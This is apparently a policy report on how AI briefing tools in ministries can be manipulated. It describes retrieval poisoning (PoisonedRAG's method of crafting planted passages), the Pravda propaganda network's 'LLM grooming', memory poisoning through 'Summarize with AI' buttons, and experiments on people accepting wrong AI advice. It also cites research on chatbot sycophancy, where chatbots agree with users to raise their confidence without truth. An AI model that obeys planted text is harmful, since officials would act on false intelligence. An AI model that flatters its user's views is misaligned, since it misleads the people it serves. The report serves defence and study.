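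The defences against hidden instructions would not stop this, because the tool is working as designed and accurately reporting what it found. A filter that looks for commands would find none in an ordinary news story. IntentGuard, which lists the instructions a model is about to follow, would list only the ministry's own. Separate readers would fill in their forms correctly, recording on five of them that the engineers had gone.

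### Writing for the search

The search commonly scores a passage by multiplying each number in its list by the number in the same position in the question's list, then adding up the results. The score depends on what the passage is about, not on who wrote it or whether it is true, so an attacker who can guess the question can write a passage that ranks highly. In the week of the talks, an attacker can easily guess that a foreign ministry will ask whether the troops have left.

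*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents. The researchers reasoned that the search must select the planted text and that the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it, so they wrote a separate part of the text for each purpose. They used GPT-4 to write about 30 words of false information that would produce the attacker's answer, such as a report that Apple's Tim Cook had become head of OpenAI. They then put the target question itself in front to make the text as similar as possible to the question, so that the search would select it.

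Researchers planted texts in a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages to make an AI tool give answers chosen by an attacker. They planted five texts for each of 100 questions, without access to the model, the search software or the rest of the collection. A tool running on Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. In a collection of 21 million passages, the rate for the same questions was 95%. A large collection gives little protection because the model receives only the few passages that the search ranks highest.

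Planting false statements also worked better than planting instructions. The attack succeeded 62% of the time when the planted texts contained the question and an instruction to give the wrong answer.

The test favoured the attacker because the tool retrieved five passages per question and the researchers had planted five, so almost everything the model read was false. The success rate fell when the tool retrieved more passages, because the extra ones included genuine text. The questions also had short factual answers, which most of a minister's questions do not. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that a later attack, CorruptRAG, outperforms earlier ones while planting only one text per question.

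Zou and colleagues tried several defences. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87%, so an attacker does not have to guess the exact words. A test for unnatural language could not separate planted texts from honest ones. Deleting duplicates changed nothing, because GPT-4 had worded each planted text differently. Two more advanced designs still gave the attacker's answer 77% and 78% of the time. One of them checks whether the retrieved passages are relevant, and the planted texts were extremely relevant.

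### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt outside the laboratory to fill the web with such material is Russian. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The network, now usually called Pravda, published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). It copies Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing itself, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder gives an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the network's sites.

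Researchers concluded that the network was writing for language models because it published millions of articles that hardly anyone read. They call this tactic LLM grooming. The articles could reach a model as training data or through a web search. The developers of TildeOpen, a language model, excluded the network's sites from their training data, but a tool built on the model could still retrieve those pages later.

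Planted stories also reach more reputable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites among Wikipedia's references, so a ministry that blocks the network but trusts Wikipedia may still receive the network's claims.

Language models have made it cheaper to produce many versions of a story. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 websites in an AI-driven influence campaign and found that 50 had published at least one article containing scraps of the model's instructions. One scrap was a note confirming that the model had followed an order to talk about Putin positively.

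### How often chatbots repeat planted claims

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. It reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, tested four chatbots the following month and got a much lower figure. The researchers asked each chatbot 13 questions several times, from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

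In their own test, nearly all the Pravda citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched the network's stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. They attribute this to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. If the only pages about a subject are false, a search will return them, whether or not anyone wrote them for a chatbot.

A much larger study also found low rates. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% matched Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view of an event also cast doubt on it.

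GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately drew its questions from data voids and found far higher rates. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

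One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Asked eight times, Mistral gave four kinds of answer, from no evidence of a capture to a flat statement that it had happened. Claude repeated the claim but added that it had found only Russian state media reports citing the Russian defence ministry, and no independent confirmation.

The think tank Demos got results between these extremes, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). It collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without saying where they came from, and 52% rebutted them.

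Much of the disagreement among these studies comes from their choice of questions. A member of the public who asks about the war in Ukraine will usually get an answer drawn from well-reported news. A minister's desk officer might ask whether a particular unit left a particular village last night, when perhaps two reporters work within an hour's drive. The GDI questions are much closer to the desk officer's, so a ministry should plan for the higher rates.

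Data voids do not fully explain why assistants cite hostile sources, however. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to these sources. Most were to overt Russian state media and institutions, which the assistants rarely identified as state-affiliated, and the citations appeared most often on well-documented subjects. The answers were generally factual, so the study measures exposure to these sources more than deception by them. A foreign ministry still has good reason to have its tool search in a hostile neighbour's language, but those searches are likely to return that state's official version of events.

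### Poisoned memory

Many assistants now have a memory, a set of saved notes that they add to the context of later conversations. A note might record that the user prefers short paragraphs. If an attacker can use a web page to add a note, one visit to that page can affect briefings for months.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant instructions in AI assistants' memory for marketing. Its researchers reviewed 60 days of links in email traffic and identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields that included finance, health and legal services. Most were behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing instructions to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. Free software adds such buttons to a website, so a lobbyist would need no technical skill to use them.

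The researchers counted attempts, and say that success varied between assistants and over time. Some attacks that had worked on Microsoft's Copilot no longer did. Laboratory results show what can happen without good protection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an attack that inserted entries into an agent's memory 98.2% of the time using only ordinary queries. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that take effect in a later session, so a supplier's good score on prompt injection is little evidence that its product resists them.

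Suppose the haulage lobbyist emails the desk officer a link to a freight report, with a summary button that also tells the AI tool to remember the lobbyist's website as a trusted source. If the officer clicks the button in March, the tool still treats the website as an authority on the crossing in May, and nothing in the documents it is given that day would explain why. The simplest protection is to switch memory off in any tool that drafts briefings and keep lasting preferences in the standing instructions, which the ministry controls. If staff need memory, they should review the saved notes regularly and delete any they did not create. Microsoft also recommends that security teams search email for links that open an AI assistant and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source" in the address.

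### Restricting the collection

The most direct defence against planted sources is to limit where the tool searches, for example with an exclusion list that blocks known propaganda sites. When GDI tested a list of 191 sites with Claude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of the 34. The sample is small, but the result is plausible because other sites carry the same claims. An exclusion list also cannot cover sites that attackers have only just set up.

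An approved list is stricter because the tool searches only sources the ministry has chosen. In the border example, the list would keep out the regional site with the planted report and three of the sites that copied it. The fifth article, on a national newspaper's live blog, would get through because the newspaper is reputable.

An approved list also reduces coverage. The regional site may be the only outlet with a reporter near the river, and next month it may be the first to publish a true report of shelling. The list would also exclude the neighbour's state media, which the ministry needs in order to know what the neighbour is claiming. By contrast, *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, says that all relevant available information should inform US intelligence analysts' work.

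A ministry can keep most of the coverage by dividing the collection in two. The tool may use approved sources as evidence for an assessment, but it may report material from the open web only as an attributed claim in a separate part of the draft. To measure how much coverage this restriction loses, staff could rerun the past three months of border items without the open web and count how many true developments the tool would have missed or reported late. If the number is high, the ministry needs more approved sources near the crossing, such as a local stringer or more frequent satellite images.

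### Grading sources and counting origins

Grading tells the tool and its users how far to trust each source. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) uses a simple measure:

credibility rate = (cited sources rated credible) ÷ (cited sources that have a rating)

The measure leaves out unrated sources. If only the national newspaper and a haulage trade paper have ratings, and both count as credible, the draft on the withdrawal scores 100%. A ministry should therefore treat an unrated source as weak until someone has examined it, and grade each report separately from the outlet that published it. The newspaper may generally be careful, but none of its staff saw the engineers leave.

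To find out who did, the desk officer or the software has to trace each article back:

| Article | Source it gives | Where it got the story |
|---|---|---|
| Regional news site, Tuesday, 9 p.m. | A villager | First report (planted) |
| Second regional site, 11 p.m. | The same villager | First regional site |
| Haulage trade paper, Wednesday, 1 a.m. | "Local media" | Second regional site |
| Foreign-language news site, 2 a.m. | The trade paper | Trade paper |
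| National newspaper's live blog, 5 a.m. | "Several outlets" | The earlier articles |

Five articles have one origin, and the difference matters a great deal to the assessment. Suppose the ministry had thought there was a 20% chance that the engineers had left, which is odds of 0.25 to 1. Suppose also that an honest report of a departure is three times as likely to appear if they have left as if they have not. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by three:

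five independent reports: 0.25 × 3⁵ = 60.75, a probability of about 98%

one report: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of about 43%

If the neighbour would have planted the story whether or not the engineers had left, the report is not evidence, so the probability stays at 20%.

Software can do part of this tracing by comparing publication times, following links and grouping articles that rely on the same witness. Comparing the wording is not enough, as the failed duplicate filter in *PoisonedRAG* showed. The search can then give each origin only one of the eight places in the context. In this example that frees four places, so the attaché's cable, which uses the old name of the village, is more likely to get one.

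A determined attacker can invent five villagers and quote a different one on each of five sites. Counting the separate origins of a claim therefore works best if the ministry also checks whether any of them is outside the attacker's control. A report from the ministry's own attaché or an image from a commercial satellite is much harder to fake than a quotation.

### Dissent and citations

The question "Have any soldiers left?" tends to retrieve articles about soldiers leaving, so the tool should also search for evidence that they are staying. That search would find Monday's cable about the concrete foundations, and perhaps a complaint to the consulate from a farmer whose road the army has closed until spring. The draft should put the best of this evidence next to the claim it contradicts.

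Dissenting sources need grades too, or the tool will present a planted claim as one side of a genuine dispute. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, about a third of the answers that cited Pravda sites without endorsing their claims included the sites among "conflicting reports".

Each claim in the draft should also link to the exact passage that supports it, so that the desk officer can check it in seconds. A list of web pages at the end is much less useful. According to the same study, chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers, and GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing any citations. But a link proves only that a passage exists, not that it is reliable, and all five links in the withdrawal item would work.

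US intelligence agencies' sourcing rules are a good model for what to add. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) requires a numbered note wherever a judgement depends on a source. The note should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form, so here it would direct the desk officer to the first regional site rather than the newspaper. A source descriptor then covers anything that affects the source's quality, including its access to the events, its motives, its age and the possibility of deception. For the regional site, it might read: "Unrated local outlet; one unnamed villager; no photographs; the neighbour would benefit if we believed this."

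The directive also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which describes the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole and identifies which ones support or contradict each other. With such a statement, the briefing might read: "A single unconfirmed report, repeated by four other outlets, says that some engineers left on Tuesday night. Our attaché saw permanent foundations on Monday. We have no satellite images since then." This is longer than the tool's one-sentence draft, but it shows the minister how little is known.

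ICD 206 predates these tools, but according to Pangea Research, a companion standard for open-source material, ICS 206-01, covers how analysts should document their use of AI and handle information that a commercial provider has repackaged. A tool's summary is similar to repackaged information, so the briefing should cite the documents behind the summary and say that a tool wrote the summary.

Agencies must also keep, for at least a year, a record of any source that may change or disappear, such as a web page. The ministry should have its tool save a copy of every page it retrieves, because the neighbour's service can delete the first report as soon as the talks end.

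## How readily analysts and officials accept wrong AI advice

Source notes and saved web pages protect a minister only if somebody reads them before the minister acts. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that nobody had traced to its sources in time. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

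### The report on the Chinese ship

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined publicly available information with secret signals intelligence from intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN could not find out what the cargo was.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made it look like conventional intelligence, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The military planned an interception. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that the analyst had used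 a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war" (quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*, 2026).

The analyst had the first chance to catch the error, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest and the intercepts. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the analyst tried. Putting the conclusion into a standard report format did not test it, but a reviewer could have done so at that stage by asking for the exact passage that mentioned nuclear components. If anyone reviewed the report before it went out, they also missed the error.

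People who received the report had less information. They could have asked how the analyst had identified the cargo, but they apparently did not know that a chatbot had done it. The planners had the strongest reason to check the sources, because boarding a Chinese ship could have led to an armed conflict between the two countries. But no one looked more closely until aircraft had taken off.

CNN's sources said that AI tools vary across the government and that no shared standard governs how staff check the results, according to Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, but a former senior official suggested that this matters little because the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". The Pentagon would not comment on specific intelligence reports.

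This was an error, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone tampered with the chatbot or planted a document for it to find. But a manipulated answer could have reached the report's recipients the same way, because they saw a conclusion in an official format and not the material behind it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* repeats CNN's point that analysts have long feared a "catastrophic miscalculation" if countries rely on poor or corrupted data.

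Officials caught the error in time to stop the operation by checking the intelligence behind the report, which evidently did not support the chatbot's answer. An attacker might have defeated this check by planting a false manifest in a shipping database. Officials might then have found a document that agreed with the report, and the boarding party might have gone ahead.

One near miss cannot show how often people accept wrong AI advice. The public knows about this case because officials noticed the error and four people spoke to CNN. A false report that nobody questioned would not become public this way. To estimate how often people accept wrong advice, researchers have to knowingly give them false advice.

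### Measuring trust with pictures of aircraft

Armed forces have suffered from both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries failed. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to the accidents. The crew of the warship USS Vincennes made the opposite error in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

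Horowitz and Kahn measured how people respond to advice in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's.

All participants began with five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had ten or seven seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. After the participant's first answer, an adviser usually recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and the participant could keep or change the answer. In about one round in nine, there was no advice and the first answer stood. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested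 and trained or still in testing and training. They randomized whether the advice was right.

The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits. They scored each person's AI background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. As expected, reliance peaked in the middle group. People with a moderate background had a 25% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most.

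These percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they are not rates of automation bias. A person who never listened to the adviser would score zero but would also lose the benefit of its good advice. The upper end of the curve is uncertain because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The most relevant finding for a ministry may be that people who could do the task themselves relied less on the adviser. Participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time.

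In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture. They counted switching to wrong AI advice as automation bias, and not switching to right AI advice as algorithm aversion.

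| Result in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted, wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row has higher percentages mainly because it leaves out the trials in which the advice was right. Nobody can follow wrong advice in those trials, so including them makes the rate look lower. The advice was wrong about half the time, which means that the cadets received it in roughly 258 trials and the public in roughly 796:

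cadets: 20 ÷ 258 ≈ 7.8%

public: 143 ÷ 796 ≈ 18.0%

Kahn and colleagues then adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, which changed these figures only slightly. The adjusted rates are more useful to a ministry, which wants to know what happens when its tool is wrong. The cadets' rate is still imprecise because it rests on so few mistakes. Its 95% confidence interval is 4.4% to 12.1%, and the public's is 15.0% to 21.3%.

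Even the adjusted rates may understate how persuasive the wrong advice was. The advice could mislead only participants whose first answer was right. Some had probably already chosen the wrong answer before the adviser recommended it, but they still seem to be counted in the total.

The 45% figure for algorithm aversion has a more serious problem of the same kind. If about 258 of the cadets' trials came with right advice, 229 rejections would mean that they rejected it almost nine times in ten. Yet the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right without help, so their first answers must often have matched the advice. The count probably includes many trials in which cadets already agreed with the adviser and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. These counts only weakly support their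 conclusion that people reject right advice much more often than they accept wrong advice.

### Does training explain the cadets' result?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better at judging when to trust the adviser. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". The cadets were also more cautious about AI. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than humans, whereas far more of the public sample agreed than disagreed.

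Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference in the public sample. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the cadets respond to good reasons for confidence.

However, an attacker could exploit this habit of trusting a tested system more. The habit is normally sensible, and the cadets could not have known that the researchers had assigned the system's description and the correctness of its advice at random, so that one had nothing to do with the other. But a supplier's assurance or a ministry's approval can also make officers more willing to follow a tool whose answers someone has manipulated since the tests.

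The study can't show that training caused the difference between the groups, because it didn't compare trained cadets with untrained ones. West Point may have selected people who were already careful. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample.

The surveys took place in 2022 and 2025, and ChatGPT and similar tools became available to the public in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and because the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first reason is convincing for the task itself. The second is less convincing, because people who have used a chatbot for two years and seen its mistakes may treat its advice differently. Kahn and colleagues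 themselves attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the tools that appeared after 2022.

Skill at the task is another possible explanation. The public sample got 52% of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would produce, compared with the cadets' 77%. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment that included practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may not have removed the whole effect of skill.

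The same analysis also weakens the case for training in AI specifically. Once Kahn and colleagues accounted for which group a participant belonged to, a stronger AI background did not predict fewer mistakes, which suggests that knowing about AI was not what protected the cadets. Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey offers some evidence in favor of such training. Among people who did poorly in practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from around 50% to nearly 70% with more AI background. General training in making decisions under pressure could also have helped the cadets, but neither study isolates its effect.

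Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the explanation and leave the cause to later research. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), goes further. In the article, Horowitz says the result suggests training could be effective, but adds that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A ministry would be justified in trying such training, but not in assuming it will halve its officers' mistakes.

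### From aircraft to written assessments

Most of the differences between the desk officer's task and the aircraft task make wrong advice harder for the officer to reject. A participant in the experiment could look at the picture again and compare it with a guide, but a desk officer who reads that the troops at the crossing are "probably on an exercise" has no guide to what an exercise looks like. The evidence is in eight passages, and the officer may have time to open only two.

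The adviser's reliability also matters. In the aircraft experiments, the adviser was right only half the time, and a ministry would not keep a tool that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If that holds for briefings, an officer who has read two hundred sound drafts may be more likely to accept a wrong one than the participants in those experiments were.

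Research on other kinds of work suggests that people accept wrong AI advice in large part because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which reports the experiment, adds that people who were more sceptical of AI and automation overlooked fewer of the system's errors. About half the participants had answered the attitude questions a week before the task, so the task could not have shaped their answers.

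Paying participants for good performance did not improve it. The researchers think the participants were already trying hard, which implies that urging ministry staff to be careful will achieve little if checking remains laborious. An official can accept a draft about the crossing with one click, but correcting it may mean finding and reading the attaché's cable, rewriting two paragraphs and explaining the change to the head of department.

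These participants were paid online workers with no professional knowledge of the material. Research does not settle whether experts do better in their own field, though it would be reasonable to expect so. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data and make decisions. They found disagreement about whether experts show automation bias, even among studies of similar systems that suggested one answer for the user to accept or reject.

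Ziadeh and Knoche report that experts depend less on an AI system's explanation of a particular recommendation, because they can often decide from the raw data. A doctor, for example, may choose a treatment by looking at the patient's results. An officer who has followed the border for ten years might likewise know that the neighbour's army does not pour concrete for a seasonal exercise.

This advantage disappears if the expert never sees the raw data. An advisory tool saves time by replacing eight passages with two paragraphs, and a manipulated draft may leave out the concrete. The annotation study and the review are therefore compatible. Experts may resist bad advice when the evidence is in front of them and easy to check, but accept it when they would have to find the evidence themselves. This is a hypothesis, because neither work tested it on intelligence or diplomatic reporting.

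Two studies from early 2026 suggest that conversation with a chatbot can also weaken people's own judgement. In research at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the answers (Defense One, 2026). They sometimes relied on answers they knew were wrong, a pattern the researchers call "cognitive surrender". The same article quotes a concern that experienced analysts may stop using the intuition they need to recognise rare exceptions.

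The other study, from Princeton, concerned sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. Talking to a popular chatbot on its default settings affected people in a similar way to evidence confirming what they already thought, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth", as quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026). The study involved no adversary, but an attacker who wants the minister to stay calm would find it easier if the desk officer already leaned towards the exercise theory and the tool kept agreeing.

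None of these experiments tested working intelligence analysts on written assessments, and published research on such analysts is very scarce. Kahn and colleagues describe their May 2026 study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its participants were students looking at pictures. They also cite work by Lushenko and Sparrow, which found that military personnel trust AI in principle but hold conservative views on its proper use. Officers' statements about what they would do are weaker evidence than their behavior when a draft is wrong. The case of the Chinese ship involves a real analyst, but it is a single case with no comparison.

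### Slanted advice

An attacker could try to shift an official's opinion gradually, without having the tool state anything false, by making it argue for one view a little more strongly each day. Wang and colleagues tested slanted advice on a single choice, with language models acting as the users. In every setting they tried, hidden instructions in one provider's text led more of these simulated users to pick that provider's product. The effect on people could be much smaller, and the study offers no way to estimate by how much.

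Slanted advice probably sways people less when they already know the subject. A minister who has supported an economic policy for years usually has reasons for it and has heard the opposing arguments. But a minister's belief about whether soldiers left a crossing last night depends almost entirely on what the briefing says.

False facts can therefore change a decision without any persuasion in the usual sense. In the example of the planted withdrawal story, a reasonable reader who took the five articles for independent reports would be nearly certain that the engineers had left. The reader's political views would not have to change, so an experiment that measured only political opinions would miss this influence.

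Facts and opinions overlap somewhat in an assessment. "The deployment is routine" depends on evidence about tents and foundations, but also on a judgement about the neighbour's intentions, on which a minister may have firm views. Firm views may resist slow pressure, but a desk officer who asks about the same crossing every morning would see the slanted argument every day. Neither the aircraft experiments nor the one by Wang and colleagues measured how months of repetition would affect a person's judgement.

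A minister who develops ideas in conversation with a chatbot, as Karsten Wildberger says he does, gives it more chances to argue for a position than a minister who reads two edited pages. Senior politicians have long experience with people who want something from them, which might help them resist. But that experience may help less with an advisory tool, because it appears to work for the minister, whereas lobbyists usually declare whom they work for.

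### Senior officials

None of these experiments studied ministers, permanent secretaries or generals as a distinct group, so how senior officials would respond can only be inferred. Horowitz and Kahn justify surveying the public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, not people in the White House. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with officers in the middle and later stages of their careers, whose age and experience could make them more or less prone to these mistakes.

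Seniority could plausibly make officials more or less likely to accept wrong advice. A minister may have seen enough confident briefings turn out wrong to distrust all of them. But a minister covers dozens of subjects, has a few minutes for each, and knows most of them less well than the desk officer does. On the details of one river crossing, the minister is probably the least expert person in the chain. In the aircraft experiments, people who were worse at the task relied more on the algorithm.

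In the aircraft experiments, participants also knew whether their adviser was an algorithm or a human, but senior officials often won't. By the time the border item reaches the minister, two people have edited it and the page carries the ministry's crest. Scepticism about AI can't protect readers who don't know that AI was involved, and the people who received the report on the Chinese ship apparently didn't know. Researchers could test this by giving senior officials the same false assessment with and without a note that a tool drafted it, and by varying whether a trusted colleague has approved it.

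Survey participants also lost nothing if they misidentified an aircraft, while an official who ignores a true warning about nuclear components could lose a great deal. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people grew more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose. Such caution might lead an official to demand another check. In the case of the ship, however, the stakes seem to have pushed people towards quick action, because the chatbot had put forward the frightening possibility. An attacker who wants to cause alarm could count on the same reaction.

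Some officials will follow wrong advice because their organisation tells them to. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault belongs to the senior people who wrote them. An experiment on individuals would not detect this problem. A minister can have the same effect without a written procedure by praising the speed of AI-drafted briefings and asking why one desk still takes until noon.

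The aircraft studies also measured only what people do with advice they receive. Kahn and colleagues could not test omission errors, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert. In a briefing, an omission may be the hardest manipulation to notice. If the tool leaves out the attaché's report of concrete foundations, the minister has no wrong statement or recommendation to question, and will probably spend those few minutes on another item.

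## Designing human review that catches a manipulated briefing

Governments often respond to worries about AI advice by promising to keep "a human in the loop". The border briefing already passes through two people before it reaches the minister, but neither is likely to notice a cable the tool left out. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that systems that reduce people's mental workload also encourage automation bias.

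A reviewer becomes a control only when the ministry has stated what that person sees, how long they have and what they may stop. For the border item, it could set these terms:

| Person | What they see | Time | What they may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk officer | Overnight cables, then the tool's draft and its eight passages | 45 minutes | The item |
| Second reader | Whatever a keyword search of the cables finds, but not the draft | 20 minutes | The item, until the head of department decides |
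| Head of department | Both readers' conclusions and the edited draft | 10 minutes | The item or the whole page |
| Minister | The final text, with a label | 2 minutes | Any decision that rests on the item |

The desk officer records a judgement before seeing the tool's, opens the passages behind the key claims and looks for evidence against the conclusion. A colleague checks the item without the tool, and the final text includes a note on what the tool contributed. Most of the evidence for these steps comes from medicine and online experiments, so it shows how people handle wrong advice in general rather than a manipulated briefing.

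### Recording a judgement first

Before opening the tool, the officer reads the cables and writes one line: "Likely staying, about 70%, because of the foundations." The officer can use the probability scale in the US directive *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), on which "likely" means 55% to 80%.

Reviewers have to be allowed to answer "I don't know." *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gave people six hard questions and let some of them consult a chatbot that was prone to invent answers. AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong.

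*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accept advice. Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion with an explanation, while others faced an obstacle, such as having to decide before they saw the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, participants chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with an explained suggestion and 27% with an obstacle, compared with 49% for people working alone. The obstacles recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. No obstacle worked significantly better than another, so the study doesn't show that deciding first works best.

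Professionals showed a smaller effect. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's opinion from the start, and they agreed with the findings it flagged 71% of the time. The other eight had to record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, and they agreed 65% of the time. Both groups took about 190 seconds per image on average.

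Committing first has a cost when the tool is right. On the findings with the clearest answers, radiologists who committed first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they scored 94% and the others 96%. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, the step raises average accuracy only when:

4p > 2(1 − p), or p > 1/3

These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the calculation shows why an office that judges the step by average accuracy might drop it. No ministry would keep a tool that was wrong a third of the time. But an attacker chooses which item the tool gets wrong, so it is reasonable to accept a few extra errors on freight volumes in order to catch a false report about the troops.

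People also tend to keep a judgement once they have recorded it. The radiologists changed only 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed. If the officer has already read the planted withdrawal story elsewhere, an uncompromised tool may not change the officer's mind. The officer should therefore include the evidence for the judgement in the recorded line.

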